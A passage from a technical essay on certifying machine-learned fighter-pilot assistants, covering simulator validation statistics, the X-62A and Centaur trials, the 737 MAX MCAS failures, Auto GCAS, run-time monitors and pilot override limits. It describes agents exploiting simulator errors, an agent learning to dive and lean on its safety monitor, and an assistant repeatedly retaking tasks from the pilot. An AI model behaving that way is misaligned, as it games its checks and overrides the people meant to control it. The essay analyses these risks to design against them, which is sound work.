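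A simulator that helps develop software would probably come under DO-330, the standard for software tools. F2's training simulator is such a tool, so an applicant who also used it for testing might have to satisfy both sets of requirements.

### Earning credit for a descending turn

Suppose the applicant wants partial credit for the claim that F2's descending turns keep the fighter at least 500 feet above the ground. The applicant first states the intended use, because a simulator that is accurate enough for this claim can be useless for predicting whether a missile will hit. The statement includes the range of conditions, such as starting heights of 2,000 to 15,000 feet and speeds of 350 to 550 knots.

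Next, test pilots fly 30 such turns while instruments record height, speed and load. Engineers give the simulator the same control movements and compare the results. They should keep these flights separate from any they used to adjust the simulator, just as developers keep a test set separate from training data.

The engineers then quantify the mismatch. Suppose the real aircraft loses 40 feet more than the simulated one on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 50 feet. Allowing two standard deviations beyond the average gives an uncertainty of 140 feet. Padfield and colleagues compare the uncertainty, U, with the margin, M, between the prediction and the limit:

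confidence ratio = M / U

If the simulator predicts that a turn will bottom out at 800 feet, the margin above the 500-foot limit is 300 feet, and the ratio of that margin to the simulator's possible error is about 2.1. If it predicts 600 feet, the ratio is 0.7, so the error could be larger than the margin. Padfield and colleagues suggest setting a minimum acceptable ratio. An average error can also hide large errors in a few situations, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends measuring errors in extreme cases separately.

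The claim should stay within the region that the flights validated. A turn at 450 knots lies between conditions that the pilots flew, but one at 650 knots lies outside them and close to the speed of sound, where the airflow behaves differently. Extrapolation can be reasonable, and Padfield and colleagues note that a prediction a short way outside the validated region may deserve as much confidence as one across a wide gap inside it. But the applicant needs a physical reason to expect the same behaviour outside the region.

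Finally, the applicant checks the simulator's predictions in flight. Engineers record its predictions for some new turns, including those with the smallest margins, before pilots fly them. For the riskier turns, pilots can treat 10,000 feet as the ground, although engineers have to correct for the thinner air.

### What 300,000 runs without a failure prove

Height above the ground gives engineers a margin to measure on every flight. For the share of F2's recommendations that are dangerously wrong, they have to count failures over many runs. If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

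(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show that F2 fails less than once in 100,000 runs, the applicant therefore needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. If each run lasts two minutes, that is 10,000 hours of simulated combat. Running at normal speed, 1,000 copies of the simulator could finish in ten hours. A test team flying ten engagements every day would need 82 years to complete the same number.

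A system that only just meets the target will nearly always fail this test. If F2's true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure. At 1 in a million, the chance is 74%. The applicant can allow for one failure by increasing the number of runs to about 474,000, but must decide this before testing starts. If the makers retrain F2 after a failure, the count restarts from zero because the result is a new network.

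The bound also holds only for the mix of situations in the simulation. Suppose 300 of the 300,000 runs take place at low level in mountains. F2 does not fail in any of them, but its failure rate there could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. If one real attack in ten happened in those conditions, F2's overall failure rate could be about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the rate the applicant claimed. The generalisation bound for F1 has the same weakness.

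Running the simulator for longer does nothing about its own errors. Let d be the share of engagements in which F2 would succeed in the simulator but fail in reality. Then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

More simulated runs reduce the uncertainty in the first term but leave d unchanged. If the applicant flies 30 engagements and F2 succeeds in all of them, as the simulator predicted, d could still be about 10%, by the same 3/n rule. By themselves, 300,000 simulated runs and 30 flights support a claim that F2 fails in no more than about 1 in 10 engagements.

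That calculation is too pessimistic where engineers understand the physics and can measure a margin on every flight, as they can for the descending turn. It is reasonable for an enemy missile's guidance, because engineers may have only an intelligence estimate of how it works and no flights to compare with their model.

### An agent that trains on the simulator's errors

Reinforcement learning makes d larger than it would be for a tactic chosen by other means. Suppose F2 can choose among 1,000 manoeuvres, each of which would really save the aircraft 80% of the time. The simulator's estimates of these survival rates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Training favours the manoeuvre with the highest estimate, which will be about 96% on average. That manoeuvre's real survival rate is still 80%, and its estimate is the highest only because the simulator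 overestimates it the most.

Testing F2 on the same simulator would give 96% again, because the test repeats the error that training selected. A million runs would make that figure more precise but would not remove the error. Training and testing on one simulator is therefore circular, even if the test uses new starting positions.

The nearest public example from a fighter is the US programme that put AI agents into an F-16. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no limits to stop them overloading the airframe. The developers added such limits before the live flights. Some of the early wins may therefore have depended on manoeuvres that would have overloaded a real aircraft.

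*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) compared several small-drone controllers in simulation and in flight, which gives some idea of how much performance can change. All of them eventually reached the commanded position in both, but a measure that adds up tracking errors over time, with more weight on later ones, was 35–60% worse in flight. That would be a serious loss for F3, which has to get the turn right within seconds.

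Developers can make an agent less dependent on one set of errors by varying the simulator during training, a method called domain randomisation. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) used it for a small interceptor drone. The flight model came from only three flights and fitted the data imperfectly, with no correlation above 0.8, yet the trained agent worked on the real aircraft. F2's makers could make the simulated missile turn up to 20% more or less tightly. This would probably make F2 more cautious, and it would help if the real missile fell within that range, but not if the missile behaved in a way nobody had included.

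The applicant should also test F2 on a second simulator built by a different team. If its errors are independent of the first simulator's, the manoeuvre that scored 96% will score about 80%, and the applicant will discover the problem. But if both teams took the missile's turning ability from the same intelligence report, the second simulator will have the same error. The authority should therefore ask where each important number came from as well as who wrote the code.

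The choice of validation flights matters too. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) proposes checking learned simulators on the actions that the tested policy selects. The same principle applies to F2's simulator. The 30 turns flown by test pilots would validate it only for turns that test pilots like to make. If F2 tends to select a steeper turn with a late reversal, the pilots should fly that turn.

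### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme has run the longest public series of flight trials. It began in 2019 and used close-range dogfights to build trust in combat AI. In its simulated contests in August 2020, agents fought each other in virtual F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. One entrant, described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), switched between several learned policies, each specialised for part of the fight. The contest compared tactics inside a simulation, so it could not show whether they would work in an aircraft.

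In December 2022, four teams loaded their agents into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes several flights over several days, with various starting conditions but simulated opponents and weapons. A safety pilot was on board to take control if necessary. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The announcement does not give the size or nature of those differences, which an authority would most need to know.

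The agents flew against a crewed F-16 in 2023. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft were just over a second apart, too close for a safety pilot to be the only protection.

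Two pilots in the X-62A monitored its systems and switched between agents. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they never had to take over the flying in 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. If each flight were an independent trial of the same software, this record would show with 95% confidence that pilots would have to take over on fewer than about 13% of flights. But Kohler reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. The last flight therefore tested a different system from the first, so even 13% is too favourable.

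The trial was meant to show that the team could test such agents safely in air combat, and it provides good evidence that they could. Breaking Defense reported that officials withheld the agents' win-loss record on national security grounds, so outside readers cannot compare the agents' success in the air with their success in simulation. DARPA continued the combat flights in 2024.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test pilot's paper, also notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face jamming-like conditions or uncooperative opponents, and that the developers had to work with a fixed set of inputs, actions and tasks. In the 27 intercepts that D'Urso reported in 2026, the agents did steer by a real infrared sensor, but intercepting a target is a different task from escaping a missile.

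The X-62A has also flown with a protective layer of the kind F3 needs. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that changes flight commands to keep the aircraft within set limits. In flights in September 2024, the software passed all 14 test points, including some where the pilot tried to break the limits. A human flew throughout, so the trial did not show how the software would work with a learned agent pushing against the limits many times a second.

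### Centaur over the Baltic

Helsing trained and tested its Centaur agent on Gripen simulation data before flying it, Breaking Defense reported. Centaur made its three flights in the Gripen E between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The human opponent flew a Gripen D (Felstead, 2025, *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI*).

In the third and most demanding flight, the team changed the starting positions, speeds and angles, according to Airframer. ArcticToday's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* reports that they also switched off the command-and-control data that the agent normally received. Removing the data was a useful test of robustness, since an enemy may cut the same link. But Centaur only told the pilot when to fire, so any judgement about whether a shot would have hit depended on a model of the missile.

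Helsing did not report the number of engagements, their scores, how they compared with simulation, or whether the safety pilot ever took back control. Even if the pilot never intervened, three flights are too few to rule out a need to intervene on as many as 63% of flights. Saab planned more flights for the rest of 2025, but no detailed results from them appear to be public.

### What credit F2 could earn

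F2 should get no direct credit from the X-62A and Centaur trials. They tested other software on other tasks, and their sponsors have not published the comparisons with simulation that would let an authority judge F2's simulator. The trials do make a flight programme for F2 more believable, because they show that test teams can put learned agents into fighters and keep the pilots safe.

With its own simulator evidence and a modest flight programme, F2 might earn different amounts of credit for different claims.

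| Claim about F2 | Reasonable credit for simulation | Evidence from outside the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Its turns avoid the ground and do not overload the airframe | Partial, within the validated speeds, heights and loads | Flights of turns that F2 itself recommended |
| Its turns defeat a known missile | Critical-point analysis, or partial credit if the missile model is well validated | Firings at an uncrewed target aircraft, or recordings of the real missile |
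| Pilots catch its bad advice | Partial, for pilots with similar experience of F2 | Recordings from service |
| Its turns defeat an unfamiliar missile or tactic | De-risking only | Little or none before a war |

The second row is the hardest to improve. An air force will not fire live missiles at a crewed fighter, so even F2's flight tests would use a real aircraft and a simulated missile. Firing at uncrewed aircraft would help, but a few dozen shots would be expensive, and the missiles would usually be the air force's own rather than the enemy's.

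An applicant could object that this holds F2 to a higher standard than pilots, who also learn to evade missiles from models and intelligence estimates. The MAA's test of equivalence seems to support the objection, since the applicant could test F2 and a group of pilots on the same simulator and show that F2 survives more often. If the simulated missile is too easy to defeat, that error helps both F2 and the pilots.

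But F2 and the pilots may not benefit equally. F2 has practised against that missile model millions of times and may have found its errors, while the pilots bring habits from real flying. The comparison would be fairer on a simulator F2 has never trained on, with the missile's performance varied across the range intelligence analysts consider plausible. If F2 beats the pilots across that range, the authority can reasonably accept the comparison as evidence, but not the absolute survival rate. If F2 wins only when the missile turns as slowly as the one in training, the applicant has found a fault in F2 and should not claim credit for the win.

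## Setting the limits of pilot override and automatic protection

Simulation and flight tests will not find all of F3's errors, so the applicant also has to decide what stops F3 when it makes one. The pilot can stop it, and so can conventional software that prevents the aircraft from hitting the ground. The design has to specify which of the three can override the others, by what action and how fast, and what the aircraft does next. EASA's condition for Level 2, that the human can intervene in every decision or action, covers only intervention by the pilot. Aircraft makers have faced the same choices with conventional software since the 1980s and have not all made the same ones.

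### Hard and soft limits

Envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, load, bank and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). A pilot cannot exceed a hard limit, however hard they pull, but can exceed a soft limit by using more force to overcome the controls' resistance.

Airbus chose hard limits for the A320, which entered service in 1988. In "normal law", the usual mode of its flight control computers, pulling the stick fully back produces the strongest pull-up the aircraft can safely make, up to 2.5 g (2.5 times the force of gravity) with the flaps up. The computers also limit bank to 67 degrees. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can therefore pull the stick all the way back at once, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. Fighters such as the Eurofighter Typhoon have similar protection, called "carefree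 handling". It is even more useful in a fighter, because a pilot looking over one shoulder at an opponent can't watch the instruments.

Boeing gave the 777 soft limits. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can hold a steeper bank by pushing harder. The argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that damaging an aircraft is better than crashing it. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines 747 lost control over the Pacific and pulled about 5 g while recovering, twice what the aircraft was built to take in service. The aircraft lost parts of its tail but landed safely. With a hard limit of 2.5 g, the recovery would have used more height. Defenders of hard limits can reply that the same protection might have prevented the dive.

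Some fighters combine automatic protection with pilot override. The F-16 limits its angle of attack but has a switch that lets the pilot move the tail further to escape a deep stall. On the French Mirage 2000, the pilot can pull the stick through a spring-loaded stop to get extra g-load in an emergency.

A hard limit depends on accurate sensor data. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position. Because those two agreed, the computers rejected the working sensor's readings and lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew restored normal handling by switching off part of the air data system, which removed the protection.

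Hard limits are the better choice for F3. It sends its commands through the ordinary flight controls, so their limits on load and angle of attack apply automatically. F3 does not need the freedom to overstress the aircraft in an unforeseen emergency, because the pilot can take over and do that. If the fighter has an override for its limits, only the pilot should be able to use it.

### The 737 MAX

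The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an automatic function can overpower a crew. That function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was software with no machine-learned components, and it broadly worked as its designers had specified.

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow, according to the US regulator, the FAA (2020). Boeing corrected the feel with MCAS. When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

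#### One sensor and four times the authority

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. These sensors sit outside the fuselage near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, records that a Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

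The original version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. On the day managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the new version. The House Committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

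Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, and kept that rating after the change. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and respond within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. An international review panel later found no studies to support the guidance. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that it told the FAA.

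The simulator tests behind the rating were also too easy. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, explains that Boeing tested pilots' responses by moving the stabiliser directly. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, so the pilots never faced the other warnings the same fault would set off.

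#### What the crews met

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed and height. When the crew raised the flaps, the automatic trim system, MCAS, pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots countered it with the trim switches on their control wheels, which stopped MCAS but also reset it. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few activations. The crash killed all 189 people on board.

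A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. That captain noticed the nose-down movements and turned off the stabiliser motor with two cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed. The override worked, but it depended on the crew recognising which system to turn off.

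On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. This crew did use the cutout switches, but by then the stabiliser was already forcing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the motor was on again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two flights to 346.

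Investigators disagree about how much responsibility the second crew bears. The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS alone as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB argued the crew could have recovered with the procedures in force at the time. Both can be right, but for a certifier it matters more that three crews encountered the fault, each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

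#### The redesign

Boeing already had a safer MCAS on a military aircraft, the KC-46 tanker.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as delivered | 737 MAX after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors | At least two | One | Two; MCAS stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Activations | One | Repeated, five seconds after the pilot stops trimming | One for each real approach to a high angle |
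| Authority | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no overall cap | Capped so that the pilot can still control pitch with the column |
| How the pilot stops it | Pulls back on the stick | Trim switches for a few seconds, cutout switches for good | Can overpower it with the column |

The FAA also required a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and shuts down wrong stabiliser commands. Boeing added it after a wider review found an extremely unlikely computer fault that would have needed a quick response from the pilots. Under the FAA's new rule for the stabiliser, safe flight after any foreseeable failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

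### What carries over to the example assistant

The authority of an automatic function has to match the quality of its inputs. Suppose the makers protect F3 with a monitor that pulls the aircraft up near the ground, but the monitor relies on one sensor for height. A wrong reading could then cause a violent climb for no reason or, worse, prevent a necessary one. A second sensor would help, but the monitor would also need a rule for when the two disagree. The redesigned MCAS switches itself off when its sensors disagree, which is safe because the 737 flies well enough without it. If F3's monitor switches itself off, it also has to stop F3 and give the aircraft to the pilot, because F3 would otherwise be flying unprotected.

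An automatic action that is tolerable once can be fatal when repeated. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated MCAS activation no worse than a single one. Assessors of F3 could make the same mistake by rating one manoeuvre at a time. If each turn loses 4,000 feet, three in a row take a fighter from 15,000 feet to 3,000, and the third is far more dangerous than the first. F4 could also act repeatedly. If the pilot takes back control of the radar and F4 takes it again five seconds later because the workload estimate is still high, the pilot will have to keep retaking it, as the Lion Air crew had to keep countering MCAS's movements of the stabiliser.

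The pilot must also be physically able to use the override when it is needed. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two unopposed MCAS activations the column became too heavy to move. In a fighter, the pilot's own weight can make an override difficult, since a nine-pound arm weighs 63 pounds at 7 g. A pilot in a hard turn may not manage a large stick movement, but if F3 disengages at the slightest pressure, a slumping hand may disconnect it halfway through a turn that is saving the aircraft. The applicant should set the threshold from centrifuge trials that count both failed and accidental overrides.

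Pilots have to know that the automatic protection exists. A pilot who does not know about F3's monitor may mistake its sudden pull-up for a fault in F3 and push the nose back down.

### A system that takes control from the pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can take full control of an F-16 and has a very good record. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond to a prompt, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and returns control. The Air Force began fielding it on the F-16 in autumn 2014 (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*).

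In one case, a student fainted in a turn of more than 8 g, and the aircraft fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. The instructor called three times for a recovery and got no response. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the student was less than four seconds from death when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out. Neither a warning nor a pilot override could have helped, because the student was unconscious.

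Its designers ranked three requirements. First, the system must do no harm, such as putting the aircraft out of control. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, weapon attacks or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense if pilots can switch the system off. A system that stops 98% of crashes when it is on, but annoys pilots into switching it off for half their flights, would prevent 49% of crashes, fewer than one that stops 90% and stays on all the time.

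The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR notes that pilots also insist on final authority. In the F-16, the pilot can interrupt an automatic recovery by holding a paddle switch on the stick. The recovery continues unless the pilot does this, so it still protects a pilot who is unconscious.

Testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, the failure rate is below about 1 in 550 with 95% confidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These counts are more convincing than most safety statistics because there is little doubt what would have happened to the aircraft without the system. They do not include any harm from unnecessary recoveries.

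Auto GCAS and MCAS differ most in the consequences of a mistake. An unnecessary Auto GCAS recovery usually makes the aircraft climb away from danger once, for a few seconds, whereas MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose towards the ground. In combat, however, even a climb can be harmful, since it may lift a fighter out of the valley that was hiding it from a missile's radar.

### Run-time monitors and simple backups

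A run-time monitor for F3 would work much like Auto GCAS, except that it would take control from a network instead of a pilot. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, and a simple backup that engineers can verify. A switch gives control to the backup while the backup can still recover the aircraft. The industry standard ASTM F3269 describes a similar arrangement for aircraft, and the UK notice on AI recommends conventional monitors for the same purpose. The X-62A's protective software is a related design, but adjusts commands instead of handing over to a second controller.

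The engineers have to work out when to switch. If the backup rolls upright and pulls up, the height it needs is roughly

height = V × sin γ × t + V² × (1 − cos γ) / (g × (n − 1)) + margin

V is the speed, γ the dive angle, t the time needed to roll upright and build up the load, g the acceleration of gravity and n the load in the pull-up. At 800 feet per second (about 470 knots) in a 30-degree dive, with 1.5 seconds of delay and a 5 g pull-up, the aircraft loses 600 feet before the pull-up takes effect and about 670 feet during it. With 200 feet added for errors in the map and the height measurement, the monitor has to act at about 1,470 feet above the ground. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, it has to act at about 3,700 feet.

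Engineers can test the formula in flight and develop the monitor and backup to level A without knowing how F3 works, but they still have to know how often F3 will trigger the monitor and backup. Suppose the monitor fails once in 1,000 demands. If F3 flies towards the ground once in 10,000 flight hours, the expected loss is 0.1 aircraft per million hours. If F3 does so once in ten hours, the expected loss is 100 aircraft per million hours with the same monitor. The applicant should therefore count the monitor's activations during testing and treat a high count as a fault in F3. The applicant should also penalise activations during training, or F3 may learn to dive at the ground and rely on the monitor to recover.

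A fighter that already has Auto GCAS could use it as part of this protection. But Auto GCAS's record comes from use with human pilots, who seldom need it, so the applicant would have to show that it can handle F3's demands.

#### Why monitors are poor judges of tactics

Monitors work well for flight limits because each limit is a number, the aircraft can measure how close it is to that number, and there is a safe action to fall back on. Monitoring for tactical errors usually has none of these advantages. To detect a turn in the wrong direction, software would have to work out the right one, and a monitor that could do that would be another F2. There is also no safe fallback, because levelling the wings and climbing saves an aircraft from a hillside but may be the worst available manoeuvre against a missile.

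Conventional software can check a few tactical rules, for example that F2 never recommends a turn towards a missile battery already on the map. This would catch some of F2's worst errors, but not a turn towards an undetected battery. An enemy could also use a false battery to make the software block a good turn, so it is safer for this check to warn the pilot than to take control.

### How much time the pilot has

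Where no monitor can help, the safety case depends on the pilot, and a time budget shows whether that is reasonable. Suppose a battery fires from eight miles away and the missile averages 3,000 feet per second. If we ignore the fighter's own movement, the missile arrives in 14 seconds. The warning receiver takes three seconds to detect the launch, and F1 and F2 take one second to produce a recommendation. If the turn has to begin seven seconds before the missile arrives, the pilot has three seconds left to start F3.

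The pilot has to do four things in that time. The figures below are assumptions, and a real project would measure them.

| Step | Attentive pilot | Overloaded pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the advice or the error | 0.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Understand it | 1.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Decide | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Move a hand | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Total | 2.5 s | 7.0 s |

The attentive pilot starts F3 with half a second to spare, but the overloaded pilot is four seconds late and the aircraft does not turn. From 20 miles away, the missile would take 35 seconds to arrive, and either pilot would have 24 seconds to respond, which is ample. Seven seconds seems a reasonable figure for the overloaded pilot, since a Boeing test pilot took more than ten in a simulator.

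#### Real and nominal override

Once F3 is flying, the pilot has from when its error becomes visible until the last moment when moving the stick would still help. In a dive, that moment comes at the monitor's switching height, here 1,470 feet. At 800 feet per second and 30 degrees, the aircraft descends 400 feet each second, so if the error becomes visible at 3,000 feet, the pilot has (3,000 − 1,470) / 400, or 3.8 seconds.

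| F3's error | Time available | Spare time, attentive pilot | Spare time, overloaded pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn towards a second battery, at 30,000 feet | 12 s (assumed) | 9.5 s | 5.0 s |
| 30-degree dive from 5,000 feet | 8.8 s | 6.3 s | 1.8 s |
| 30-degree dive from 3,000 feet | 3.8 s | 1.3 s | 3.2 s too late |
| 30-degree dive from 2,000 feet | 1.3 s | 1.2 s too late | 5.7 s too late |
| Wrong last-moment turn | Under 1 s | Too late | Too late |

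In the top two rows, even an overloaded pilot can use the override. In the bottom two, the override is only nominal, because the stick still disconnects F3 but nobody can move it in time. The dive from 3,000 feet is the most misleading case, because an attentive test pilot would stop F3 every time and a tired squadron pilot might never do so.

An applicant should therefore base the budget on slow responses, such as the time within which 95% of squadron pilots react, rather than the average. The trial has to include everything that would accompany the error in flight. If a faulty height sensor causes F3's dive, the pilots should also get the false height reading and every alarm the sensor sets off. As in the trial of F2's advice, the pilots should not know that an error is coming.

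Where the pilot can override the system only in name, the safety case should give the pilot no credit. A monitor may still keep the aircraft from hitting the ground during the manoeuvre, but that does not satisfy EASA's condition for Level 2, so the applicant cannot use the monitor to keep F3's classification.

### Override limits for the example assistant

Based on these calculations, F3's maximum dive angle should decrease closer to the ground, and conventional software should enforce that limit. To give an overloaded pilot seven seconds in a 30-degree dive at 800 feet per second, F3 must enter the dive at 1,470 + 7 × 400, or about 4,300 feet above the ground. A 10-degree descent at the same speed needs only about 1,500 feet. The other limits could look like this:

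| Who stops whom | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot refuses F2's advice | Does nothing | No turn |
| Pilot stops F3 | Moves the stick past a set force, or presses a button under the same hand | F3 lets go within 0.2 seconds and stays off until the pilot presses the switch again |
| Monitor stops F3 | Acts automatically at the switching height | The backup pulls up and returns the aircraft to the pilot; F3 stays off |
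| Pilot stops the monitor's pull-up | Holds a separate switch | The monitor resumes when the pilot releases the switch |
| Pilot takes a task back from F4 | Presses one button | F4 does not take that task again during the engagement unless the pilot agrees |

F3 cannot stop the pilot or the monitor, and F4 cannot start F3 or change its limits. Each press of the switch permits one manoeuvre. Before the next, conventional software checks the remaining height and speed, and F2 recommends only turns that fit them. When F3 releases control, a tone alerts the pilot, who may be looking outside the cockpit. The flight controls hold the current turn briefly instead of immediately matching the stick's position.

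Some aircraft will be lost because of these limits. The height rule stops F3 from diving steeply close to the ground, even when a dive behind a ridge might be the only way to escape a missile. The pilot can still fly that dive by hand, but if the air force wants F3 to fly it, the applicant has to accept that the override is nominal and submit the manoeuvre under whatever guidance EASA adopts for Level 3.

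Squadrons may also ask to turn the monitor off for very low flying, because it will sometimes pull the aircraft up when the pilot can see the terrain. That is reasonable when the pilot is flying by hand, but F3 should not start while the monitor is off.

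## Testing whether the tactical advice is good

With these limits in place, the example assistant could avoid the ground, always give way to the pilot and still recommend turns that get the aircraft shot down. Certification can miss that kind of failure entirely, as it would for the drone's target finder, which passes its results to a human operator. De Cacqueray and colleagues rated the target finder DAL E. They recommend full learning assurance, but no airworthiness authority would insist on it, because the drone keeps flying even if the target finder misses a missile launcher.

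They also require a minimum average precision across all types of target, but don't specify the number because the case is only an illustration. Even with a number, this requirement would measure how well the network finds targets, not whether operators make better decisions with the network than without it.

### Whether the safety case should cover tactics

An airworthiness authority is poorly placed to judge tactics. Its engineers can work out whether a turn overloads the wing, but they may lack the intelligence needed to judge whether it defeats a particular missile. Military safety targets exclude losses to enemy fire, so F2 has no agreed figure to meet. A commander may also prefer a riskier turn because it keeps the fighter between the enemy and a tanker, and an authority that could veto that choice would be helping to make decisions about the mission.

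The Military Aviation Authority seems to leave tactical merit out of certification, since its notice sets no test for it. But the notice covers software that influences the flight path, which F2 does whenever the pilot flies a turn it recommends.

One argument for including tactics is that bad advice could hurt F2's pilot, who has three seconds to judge it, whereas the drone has nobody aboard. Capdevila Llompart notes that safety-critical functions in military aviation have performance requirements that come from the mission and the threat, and gives evasive manoeuvres as an example. The customer is also a weaker check than an independent authority, because an air force that has promised F2 to its squadrons by a certain date can lower its own targets to meet it.

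Supporters of the narrower view can reply that delay also kills pilots. If F2 would save one aircraft in ten, and the authority spends two years arguing about tactics, the aircraft lost during those years will not appear in any safety case.

A reasonable compromise is for the authority to judge whether F2 does harm, and for the customer to judge whether its benefit is worth the money, the fuel and the lost position. The safety case would have to show that pilots are no worse off with F2 than without it against every threat in F2's domain. The authority could check this comparison without choosing tactics, although some of its staff would need clearance to see the threat data.

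### Who tests the advice

Testing starts with the customer's qualification requirements. For example, squadron pilots using F2 might have to survive at least 85% of simulated attacks by a listed set of missiles. Developers test the system against such requirements while they build it. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) provides guidance for this stage.

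Operational test and evaluation comes later. US law defines it as field testing under realistic combat conditions to find out whether typical military users can fight effectively with the equipment. For F2, that means testing with ordinary squadron pilots who are tired and busy, against opponents who are trying to win. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, by a European Defence Agency working group, warns in an annex that developers build AI models in test environments isolated from the real world. Operational testers are often the first people to see a model outside such an environment.

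#### JSP 936

The UK's policy on military AI is JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to "mission tactics engines", so it covers F2 whatever its DAL. The ministry distinguishes compulsory requirements ("must") from recommended practice ("should"). Several of them bear directly on tactical advice:

- The project must set and demonstrate clear performance targets, as under the Military Aviation Authority's notice.
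- Testing must cover the whole design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases.
- The project should identify what other sources of information the operator has, to show how much influence the advice will have.
- A subject-matter expert should make additional checks on AI output that supports important or risky decisions.

The last item is hard to apply to F2, because the only expert present is the pilot. Weapons instructors could instead review a sample of F2's recommendations after each sortie, which would catch recurring errors but would not help the first pilot to encounter one.

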